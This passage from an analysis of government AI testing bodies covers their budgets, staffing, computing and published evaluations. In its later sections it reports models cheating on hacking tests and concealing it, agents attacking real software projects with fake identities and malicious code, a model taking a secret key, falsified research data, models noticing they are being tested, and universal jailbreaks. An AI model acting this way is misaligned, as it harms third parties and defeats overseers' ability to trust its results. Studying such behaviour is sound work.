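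Longer tasks are expensive because testers need to know how long they take people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and uses the times of those who succeed as baselines. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million. That is over $310 an hour, and it excludes the cost of designing the tasks. In 2024, academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost about $100,000.

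If time horizons keep growing eightfold a year, tasks that are equally hard for models a year later would take a person about 256 hours. Two baselines for each of 50 such tasks would cost more than $8 million, about 40% more than IFP's whole computing budget. Each attempt would take a specialist more than six working weeks, and the models' time horizon would grow by nearly 30% in that time.

A testing body can save money by using fewer baselines. METR relies on experts' estimates for some tasks, and a tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a power company's network may not need to know how long a person would take. But estimates are less reliable than measured times, and someone still has to build a network to test on. According to a reply in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the still incomplete baselines for two of METR's task sets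 have taken several researcher-years of work. At IFP's rate, three researcher-years cost just over $1 million.

IFP's assumption is more reasonable for some parts of a test than for others. The software that runs tests and records the results can last for years. An old test can still be useful for weaker models, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be dangerous in that area. But the tasks that show the limits of the best models go out of date fastest, and those models are the main reason for having a testing body. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models.

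### Computing for long tests

IFP's $5.7 million for computing comes to about $285,000 per model if CAISI tests 20 models a year. Split across six risk areas, that is about $47,000 per area for each model. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much each attempt at a task costs and how many attempts the testers make.

Developers charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An AI agent working on a long task keeps rereading its earlier work, so it can use far more tokens than the finished result contains. For example, at an average price of $2 per million tokens, an attempt that used 50 million tokens would cost $100, and one that used 500 million would cost $1,000.

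METR has a model attempt each task six times. Testing 20 models a year on 50 long tasks would therefore take 6,000 attempts, or 300 per model. At $100 per attempt, this would cost $600,000, which is 11% of the computing funds in IFP's larger budget. At $1,000 per attempt, it would cost $6 million and exceed those funds, even though the tests would cover only one set of tasks in one risk area.

Smaller token budgets would save money, but a model might then run out of tokens before it finished a task it could have done. METR checks for this after each set of attempts. Fewer attempts would also save money but make the results less precise. With $47,000 for a risk area, testers could afford about 470 attempts at $100 each or 47 at $1,000 each. Spread over ten tasks, 47 attempts is fewer than five per task. Even if a model failed five out of five attempts at a task, its true success rate could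 still be as high as 45%.

The 8% could be enough if developers let the government use their models for free, or if CAISI mostly ran short tests. Free access would lower the bill but not the amount of computing, and CAISI would depend on the developers for the number of attempts it could make. It also wouldn't help with open-weight models, which CAISI would have to run on its own or rented chips.

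### Skilled people and laboratories

Even a highly automated test has staff costs as well as computing costs. To measure a model's time horizon, METR's staff first do the elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, then start about 1,000 attempts on the main set. These should take about a day, but staff often have to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Several reviewers then check any attempts that look like cheating before METR calculates the result.

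METR's whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't say how many people are involved, but five people working for two weeks would be 50 staff-days, or about $80,000 at IFP's cost per employee. That would cover one kind of ability in one model. METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and METR says it skips some releases partly because its capacity is limited.

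Expert red-teaming takes even more skilled labour per result. Ten specialists working for two weeks would cost about $160,000 at IFP's rate, or about $250,000 at the $310 an hour implied by the estimate for METR's baselines.

Laboratory trials can cost much more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use frontier models. They worked in a biosafety laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks such as growing human cells and assembling DNA, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

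The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The people with AI got further through the steps of most tasks, and an analysis of all the tasks together estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in success, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold improvement.

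The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would probably take about 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had, based on an ordinary sample-size calculation.

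The 153 participants attended for about 22,600 hours in total and were paid by the hour, though Hong and colleagues don't give the rate. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay would total about $570,000, and pay for a trial with 630 people would total about $2.3 million. The laboratory, materials and staff would be extra. Staff had to train the participants in safety, collect samples without revealing who had used AI, and check the results. Participants could also send several DNA samples a day for sequencing.

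The table compares these examples. The hours and numbers of attempts for METR and the smaller trial are actual figures or follow METR's usual practice, but most of the prices are assumptions.

| Work | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's attempts at 50 long tasks | 300 attempts | $100–$1,000 each (assumed) | $30,000–$300,000 |
| Human baselines for 50 tasks of 32 hours | 3,200 hours or more | Over $310 an hour | Over $1 million |
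| Ten expert red-teamers for two weeks | 100 staff-days | $1,600–$2,500 a day (assumed) | $160,000–$250,000 |
| Participants' pay in the 153-person trial | 22,600 hours | $25 an hour (assumed) | $570,000 |
| Participants' pay in a 630-person trial | 93,000 hours | $25 an hour (assumed) | $2.3 million |

A testing body could reuse the same human baselines for every model until the tasks became too easy, but it would have to pay for red-teaming and computing again for each new model, and ideally for a new laboratory trial too. Few bodies could afford a trial for each of 20 models a year, and the results would arrive too late to affect most releases. The trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the last session.

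Cheaper evidence is available, but it is weaker. When Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher there, and they said no. Such a survey takes a few hours of staff time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that outsiders may understandably distrust a developer's survey of its own employees.

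### Staff-days for each model and risk area

A simple formula shows how thinly a testing body has to spread its people:

staff-days per model and risk area = testers × working days ÷ (models × risk areas)

If 50 testers each work 220 days a year, they supply 11,000 staff-days. Testing 20 models a year in six risk areas, such as cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry, autonomy, deception and persuasion, would leave about 92 staff-days for each of the 120 combinations of model and risk area. That is roughly nine people working for two weeks. With 11 testers, each combination would get about 20 staff-days, or two people for two weeks.

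All these inputs are illustrative. Fifty testers would be half of AISI's technical staff, and 11 would be about a third of the 32 people that CAISI's budget could support. The table shows how the results change with different inputs.

| Testers | Share of time spent testing | Models a year | Risk areas | Staff-days per model and risk area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 20 | 6 | 92 |
| 50 | 50% | 20 | 6 | 46 |
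| 50 | 100% | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| 50 | 100% | 10 | 3 | 367 |
| 11 | 100% | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| 11 | 50% | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 100% | 5 | 2 | 242 |

The number of models and risk areas matters as much as the number of testers. A team of 11 that tests five models for two risks can spend far longer on each than a team of 50 that tests 20 models for six, but it learns nothing about the other 15 models or four risks. The calculation divides time equally among models, but a sensible team would spend a few days on a minor update and several months' work on a major release.

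The formula can overstate how thoroughly small teams can test models because it leaves out the work of building tests. That work takes about the same effort whether a team tests one model or 20. Suppose it takes 300 staff-days a year to keep the tests for each risk area up to date, or 1,800 for all six. The team of 50 would then have 77 staff-days left for each combination of model and risk area, while the team of 11 would have five. The larger team has 4.5 times as many people but would have about 15 times as many staff-days to test each model.

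A small team can avoid much of this disadvantage by using tests that others have built. CAISI, for example, has more time to test models when it can take tests from AISI's published software. Some tests have to be kept secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers, and these are harder to share.

A body that wants to test every major release thoroughly also needs more testers than its average yearly workload would require, because models are rarely released at even intervals. If a developer gives testers access for ten working days before a release, 50 testers can supply at most 500 staff-days. Testing six risk areas at 92 staff-days each would take about 550. If two developers planned releases for the same fortnight, the team would have only about 42 staff-days for each area of each model, even if it had little to do the following month.

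IFP's larger centre would have 39 people to monitor AI and run evaluations. If all of them tested 20 models in six areas, each model would get about 72 staff-days per area. If the test builders could join them, 109 people would be available, and each model would get about 200 staff-days per area. The true numbers would be lower, since some of these people would study foreign AI or write standards.

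### What changes when AI does the testing

AI agents can do some of testers' work. METR already uses language models, along with keyword searches, to check its test records for signs of cheating. Agents could also set up tests, restart failed attempts and try different tools to find which works best. But the time this saves is limited by how much of the total work those steps make up.

For example, suppose 92 staff-days are split into 30 to design and set up tests, 42 to run them and read the records, and 20 to check the findings. If agents did nine-tenths of the running and reading, the total would fall to about 54 staff-days, and the same team could test 1.7 times as many models. To test ten times as many, it would have to automate most of the design and checking too.

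The team might prefer to use the agents to run more attempts per model. At $100 an attempt, going from 500 to 5,000 attempts in one risk area would raise the computing cost from $50,000 to $500,000, while the 92 staff-days cost only about $146,000 at IFP's rate. Running 5,000 attempts in each of six areas on 20 models would cost $60 million a year, more than ten times what IFP's larger budget allots to computing. A team that automates its testing would therefore need to spend a much larger share of its money on computing than IFP expects.

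Checking time would also grow. If software flagged 5% of attempts as suspicious and a person spent an hour on each, 500 attempts would need about three working days of checking and 5,000 would need about 31. Reviewers could check a sample instead, but they could miss rare events. If they checked 100 unflagged attempts and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 140 undetected cases among the 4,750 unflagged attempts. That would be enough to change the result for a dangerous ability that the model shows only occasionally.

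Models are so far much less useful for deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, unlike many coding tasks, where software can check the answer. Until models improve at such judgements, an evaluator that buys more computing will still need experienced people to design the tests.

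## What the testing bodies have delivered with these resources

AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years. CAISI has published roughly one model evaluation every two months since September 2025, all of Chinese models. The EU AI Office is not known to have published any model evaluations. The clearest case of a government body adding to a developer's own tests came in September 2026, when AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in a simulation.

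### More than 30 models in two years

DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had tested "more than 30 of the most advanced models". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the same figure for work since November 2023, so the total covers about two years. That is about 15 models a year, somewhat below the 20 assumed in the cost examples above. AISI has tested several more models since the report came out, so the current total is probably higher.

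AISI did not give all these models the same tests. Its work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society, and it used some methods in only some of these areas. The earliest models date from 2022 and AISI was set up in late 2023, so it must have tested some models well after their release.

Automated tests can produce a lot of data with little labour. AISI's chemistry and biology question sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions, and AISI normally had each model attempt every question ten times. That produces at least 5,600 answers per model, and software can grade them.

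Elicitation takes more staff time. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions given to a leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Doing the same for 15 models a year would take a team 30 weeks. AISI acknowledges that it does not always do this work, often cannot fine-tune the models and does not give them as much computing power as it could. Its results may therefore understate what the models can do.

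AISI's attacks on safeguards took much less time. In every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A small outside team can therefore sometimes quickly find a serious flaw that the developer has missed or not yet fixed.

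Developers are not obliged to act on the flaws that testing bodies find. In a Commons exchange reported by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that some of those images were already illegal.

### AISI's hacking tests in 2026

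The Trends Report does not name the models behind its results, but AISI has since published more detail about a few of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test on a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In the shorter tests, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder ones. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks.

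The longer test was to take over a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. This involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and was the first model to finish the test. It was still making progress when it reached the limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

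The computing for such tests can be affordable. AISI has 95 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so five attempts at each make 475 runs. At 50 million tokens per run and the example price of $2 per million, these would cost $47,500. IFP's larger budget for CAISI would allow almost exactly that much for one risk area of one model. The real cost could be lower, because AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens for the easier tasks, or higher, because some models cost more per token. Ten attempts at the corporate network would cost $2,000 at the same token price, and the main expense is having experts build the network.

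However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

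These tests are going out of date quickly, as METR's did. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin and began to exceed what the tests could measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI now plans to build networks with active defenders, which will be harder for models to attack and will probably cost more to develop.

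AISI also has to check whether a model really solved a task. In July 2026, it reported that all five models in a study of its hacking tests had tried to cheat. AISI did 475 runs per model, or 2,375 in total, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). At 15 minutes per record, one person would need nearly 600 hours, or about 80 working days, to check them all. Reading only the models' written reasoning would miss some cases, because AISI found that models often did not mention cheating there. Nor did they reliably admit to it when asked. No model has yet got past the manual review behind AISI's published results, but AISI has warned that such checks may not keep up as models improve, according to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

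### The July incident

One of AISI's tests caused an incident outside its own systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the models internet access and ran them without the developers' filters against hacking, to see the models' full ability. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

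Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs), and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35 runs). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. Some task instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

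The incident also shows some of the hidden work in testing. AISI noticed it through general security monitoring because it had no system to watch the test as it ran. It then stopped all related evaluations, cut internal access to the most capable models and reviewed every run using software and experts. It is now adding live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and more checks that tasks are solvable, and is auditing past tests for similar behaviour. This work takes staff time that AISI could otherwise spend testing new models.

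### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations mostly compare a new Chinese model with the best American ones. The table lists five from 2025 and 2026. NIST's list of the centre's output also has an entry for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

| Model | Date | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | Published September 2025 | Performance, cost, security and censorship |
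| Kimi K2 Thinking | Model released November 2025 | Hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five areas |
| GLM-5.2 | Completed 8 July 2026 | General ability, hacking, safeguards and security |
| Kimi K3, jointly with AISI | Published 23 July 2026 | 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, and ten attempts at The Last Ones |

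The testing bodies' comparisons usually estimate how many months a model trails the leading ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI published its own comparison in the same month and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. Their compatible results make both assessments more credible, but the two bodies used scarce staff time on the same question.

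UK AISI and CAISI worked together on the next Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release on 16 July, while CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had taken 22 days from that model's release. The Kimi test was faster partly because it covered only hacking and CAISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. That estimate therefore had a larger margin of error than those for other models.

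This small test still produced a useful warning. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The first model to do so was Mythos Preview, in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. On average, though, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

### What CAISI does not publish

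In June 2026, news outlets reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the findings of its tests on frontier models. CAISI published its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the following month, so either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or CAISI could make exceptions. CAISI still publishes guidance, including the draft on uplift studies and, according to NIST, a document on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

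The instruction's effect is hard to judge because CAISI's published evaluations from the previous year were also of Chinese models. The last American models to get a separate public report were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which CAISI's predecessor and AISI tested jointly before release in late 2024.

CAISI has worked with results from newer American models, since its reports compare Chinese models with them. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers used closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which requires the developers' cooperation. Four such models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. CAISI published these results only for comparison with a Chinese model. It may have tested American models much more than its publications suggest, and tests under the separate classified programme would not appear in them.

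### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, whose AI Safety unit has roughly 40 people, is not known to have published an evaluation of any named model since its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It may have tested models privately or checked developers' own tests. Four months is also a short time to build tests, run them and give a developer the chance to respond.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports tests by OpenAI and by AISI. The table compares the two sets, but the AISI column covers only AISI's alignment tests, which looked at whether the model would misbehave unprompted.

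| | OpenAI | AISI's alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, health, factual errors, hacking, alignment and monitoring | Attacks beyond the permitted scope; helping with or sabotaging AI safety research |
| Amount | 54,218 simulated coding tasks, plus many smaller sets | 999 runs of an attack simulation, plus the research tests |
| Elicitation | Very hard or impossible hacking tasks with forbidden targets planted nearby; maximum reasoning effort | Hard hacking tasks after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that seemed to be open |
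| Access | Full access during and after training, including the model's reasoning | The model and its raw reasoning; no fine-tuning mentioned |
| Time | No fixed testing window; OpenAI built some tests after training | Not given |

In its closest equivalent to AISI's test, OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden target 55% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol, though it warned that a rate of zero in one test did not prove that Astra would respect every limit.

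AISI's simulation was much less reassuring. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project, inventing identities to deceive the project's developers and making honest contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. In its list of publications, AISI reports that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, whereas OpenAI's own test pointed in the opposite direction.

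Both results can be correct, because the tests tempted the models in different ways. OpenAI designed its test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the forbidden targets were parts of the test system. AISI based its simulation on recent attacks by models on real open-source projects, probably including the one it had discovered in July. OpenAI published the result less than six weeks after that discovery. AISI's small team contributed by running a different test based on its own experience. If it had spent the same time repeating OpenAI's test, it would probably have got zero too.

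OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases (0.06%) in the 54,218 simulated coding tasks. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. OpenAI therefore knew that the model sometimes exceeded its permission. AISI added evidence of a much more elaborate and hostile form of that behaviour, under conditions chosen to provoke it.

The main doubt about AISI's finding is whether Astra believed the attacks were real. Other AI models simulated all the outside systems, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be simulated, sometimes correctly spotting errors in the simulations. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. In earlier incidents, however,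 other companies' models attacked parts of a real environment after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

AISI's tests broadly supported OpenAI's favourable view of Astra's behaviour in safety research. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging such research on its own initiative, and very few of it refusing to help. The tests were a useful outside check, but they revealed no problem that OpenAI had missed.

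OpenAI does not say how long AISI had for its alignment tests, but it says that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days, with visible reasoning and high-volume access for two of them. In that time, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data 17 times. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did, it mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. With a few more weeks, Apollo could have tried to make the tests more realistic.

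### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's work on Mythos Preview was closer to an independent check of the developer's findings. Anthropic's system card covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyber-attacks, while AISI's public report covers only cyber-attacks. According to Narayan, AISI had access before release. It published its results within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

| | Anthropic | AISI's public report |
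|---|---|---|
| Areas | Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and hacking, among others | Hacking |
| Type of test | Automated tasks, a survey of its own staff and outside testing | Short hacking tasks and two simulated networks |
| Effort | Spread over several risk areas | Five attempts per short task; ten attempts at The Last Ones |

Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as too powerful for general release. A company might make such a claim partly as advertising, so it matters that AISI, a public body, also found a clear improvement over earlier models. AISI did not report any dangerous ability that Anthropic had overlooked, but it added a measure that outsiders could use to compare the model with its rivals, and it explained the measure's limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos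 Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks, but not whether it can attack well-defended ones.

Developers can test on much harder targets. In OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking ability, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. These tests were closer to a real attack on valuable systems than AISI's spring tests, although AISI may have done similar work that it has not published.

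### Which tests become public

The tests these bodies publish are probably not typical of all the tests they do. By late October, AISI's 2026 publication list included only four evaluations each covering a single named model: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had kept to its earlier rate of 15 models a year, it would have tested about 12 by then, and roughly two-thirds of them would have had no report of their own.

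All four reports concern hacking or an agent's behaviour during a hacking exercise. AISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, but it withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. The public record could therefore make AISI look more specialised in hacking than it is. Readers also cannot compare AISI's biological tests of a particular model with those in the developer's system card.

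Surprising results may also be more likely to be published than dull ones. If AISI tested ten models for unsanctioned attacks and wrote only about the one that carried them out, readers would overestimate how often its tests find something new. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, since a government would have good reason not to disclose a serious flaw until the developer had fixed it. AISI's Trends Report partly avoids this problem by combining results from many models, but it doesn't name them.

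Politics could influence what CAISI publishes. When it released its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. CAISI's findings may well be right, and AISI's figures for GLM-5.2 support its later ones. But an administration that presents evaluations this way has less reason to publish one in which an American model does badly.

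Testing bodies could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything dangerous by publishing a yearly list of the models they tested, with the risk areas, staff-days and length of access for each. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the work was even if the results stayed secret.

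## What the ratios imply about testing depth

Anthropic's research spending is roughly 1,300 times CAISI's budget and 250 times AISI's, while four leading developers together have about four safety staff for each member of AISI's technical staff. The money ratios are much larger because they count all of Anthropic's research, including the computing it uses to build models. Testing depth depends on the staff-days, computing and access a government body has for each model, which neither kind of ratio measures.

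### The money ratios

Anthropic's operating costs were $16.98 billion in the first half of the year, based on figures from EconoTimes, which gives an annual rate of about $34 billion. Its research spending is unconfirmed, so the table uses the earlier assumption of $10 billion for the half-year, or $20 billion a year. The table also doubles the earlier half-year safety estimate of $144 million to $639 million, giving $288 million to about $1.28 billion a year. The government figures are CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 and AISI's planned £60 million ($80.5 million) for 2026-27.

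| Anthropic's annual rate, first half of 2026 | CAISI ($15 million) | AISI ($80.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| All operating costs, $34 billion | 1 to 2,260 | 1 to 420 |
| Research, $20 billion (assumed) | 1 to 1,330 | 1 to 250 |
| Safety, $0.29–$1.28 billion (estimated) | 1 to 19–85 | 1 to 4–16 |

The research ratios don't depend much on the exact share of Anthropic's operating costs assumed to go to research. If that share were only half, the ratios would be about 1 to 1,130 for CAISI and 1 to 210 for AISI.

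All these ratios go out of date within months. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were $17.52 billion. Over a full year at that rate, they would be 870 times AISI's budget, about double the ratio for the first half, though some of the increase was a one-off charge for charitable donations. Even if the October addition raised AISI's budget to £100 million a year, and research kept the same share of Anthropic's costs, the ratio of AISI's budget to Anthropic's research spending at the third-quarter rate would be about 1 to 310, wider than before the increase.

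OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported spending on computing as $16 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $50 billion for 2026, which the company's president gave in court. The first sum is about 170 times AISI's final 2025-26 budget of £69 million ($92.6 million), and the second is about 620 times its planned budget for 2026-27. The ratio more than tripled even though AISI's staff did no less testing.

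### Why the staff ratios are so much smaller

The next table compares government staff with two outside counts of developers' safety staff: Olson's 373 people at four companies, and McAleese's 85 full-time researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Government staff | Ratio to Olson's 373 | Ratio to McAleese's 85 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's technical staff (100) | 1 to 3.7 | 1 to 0.9 |
| EU AI Safety unit (40) | 1 to 9.3 | 1 to 2.1 |
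| CAISI (about 32, estimated from its budget) | 1 to 11.7 | 1 to 2.7 |
| All three (172) | 1 to 2.2 | 1 to 0.5 |

Olson's count matches AISI's official figure better, because both seem to cover a broad range of safety jobs. McAleese used a stricter rule and counted only 50 people at AISI. Applying his rule to both sides gives a ratio of 1 to 1.7, so the apparent British lead in the last column comes from mixing two definitions.

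Comparing AISI with Anthropic alone shows where the gap between the money and staff ratios comes from. The table below starts with all of Anthropic's research spending and then removes costs that have little to do with the number of safety staff. It uses the upper estimates of Anthropic's safety spending ($1.28 billion a year) and safety staff (170).

| What the comparison counts | AISI | Anthropic | Ratio |
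|---|---|---|---|
| All research spending | $80.5 million | $20 billion | 1 to 250 |
| Safety spending | $80.5 million | $1.28 billion | 1 to 16 |
| Safety spending without computing | $80.5 million | $204 million | 1 to 2.5 |
| Safety or technical staff | 100 | 170 | 1 to 1.7 |

Most of the gap comes from research that isn't about safety, and computing accounts for most of the rest. On these upper estimates, Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year per safety worker, made up of $6.3 million for computing and $1.2 million to employ the person. AISI's entire budget comes to $805,000 per technical worker, and that money also has to pay for other staff and possibly grants.

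The second row is the closest to a like-for-like spending comparison, because AISI works on alignment and safeguards as well as evaluation. But AISI's budget excludes the public supercomputers it uses, and some developers give it model access, so the 1 to 16 ratio probably understates its resources. CAISI and the EU's AI Safety unit should be compared with developers' evaluation teams alone, but nobody has published the size of those teams.

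### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP compares Britain and the United States by the share of total government spending that goes to their testing bodies. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it matched Britain's share. That would be 57 times CAISI's current budget and about ten times what IFP thinks the centre needs.

Scaling by total public spending gives a much lower number than IFP's. AISI's first allocation for 2025-26, £66 million, was about 0.005% of that year's British public spending of roughly £1.35 trillion. The same share of annual US federal spending, roughly $7 trillion, would be about $340 million, or 40% of IFP's figure.

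The result depends on which totals go into the calculation. All those below are rounded.

| British total | American total | American equivalent of £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| All public spending, £1,350 billion | Federal spending, $7,000 billion | $340 million |
| All public spending, £1,350 billion | Federal, state and local spending, $11,000 billion | $540 million |
| All departmental budgets, £650 billion | Federal spending that Congress sets each year, $1,850 billion | $190 million |
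| Departments' day-to-day budgets, £520 billion | Federal spending, $7,000 billion | $890 million |

The second row is arguably the fairest, because Britain's total includes schools and policing, which American states and cities mostly pay for. The third row leaves out most pensions, benefits and debt interest on both sides. Only the last row comes near $850 million, but it leaves these costs out of the British total and keeps them in the American one. IFP doesn't give the totals it used, so we can only guess that it made a mismatch of this kind.

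IFP's broader point still holds after the correction, since even $190 million would be nearly 13 times CAISI's funding for 2026. But a share of public spending is a poor guide to what a testing body needs, because Britain and the United States test many of the same models. Testing GPT-6 Astra for help with biological weapons takes about the same work in London as in Washington, even though the American government spends several times as much. A larger country may have more to lose from a dangerous model, which could justify more testing, but IFP's estimate of $84 million is based on the staff and computing required for particular tasks. That estimate is close to AISI's planned budget in absolute terms.

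### Does more spending by developers create more to test?

Someone who sees the 1 to 1,300 ratio as a warning probably assumes that testing needs grow as developers spend more, that extra money lets a testing body test more deeply, and that a government can't check a developer properly without comparable resources. If all three assumptions were true, CAISI's tests would have to be extremely shallow.

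Much of developers' spending creates nothing new to test. If Anthropic doubles its computing capacity to serve twice as many customers with the same model, testers still have one model to examine. A training run that costs ten times as much also produces one model, and the testers' list of risk areas may stay the same.

But expensive models also tend to be more capable, and more capable models cost more to test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. METR earlier found that the length of tasks models can complete was growing eightfold a year. The costs of a testing body that pays people to attempt every new task could therefore rise faster than a developer's computing power.

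Wider use also increases the need for testing, because rare failures start to matter. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 100,000 conversations of a certain kind. With 100,000 such conversations a day, that happens about once a day, and with ten million, about 100 times. Testers would need about 300,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Automated trials can be cheap when the conversations are short, but software may not recognise dangerous help in a long laboratory plan.

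Testing needs grow with developers' spending, but not in a fixed proportion. The number of important releases and the length of the tests are better guides to those needs than a developer's total costs.

### Can more money buy deeper tests?

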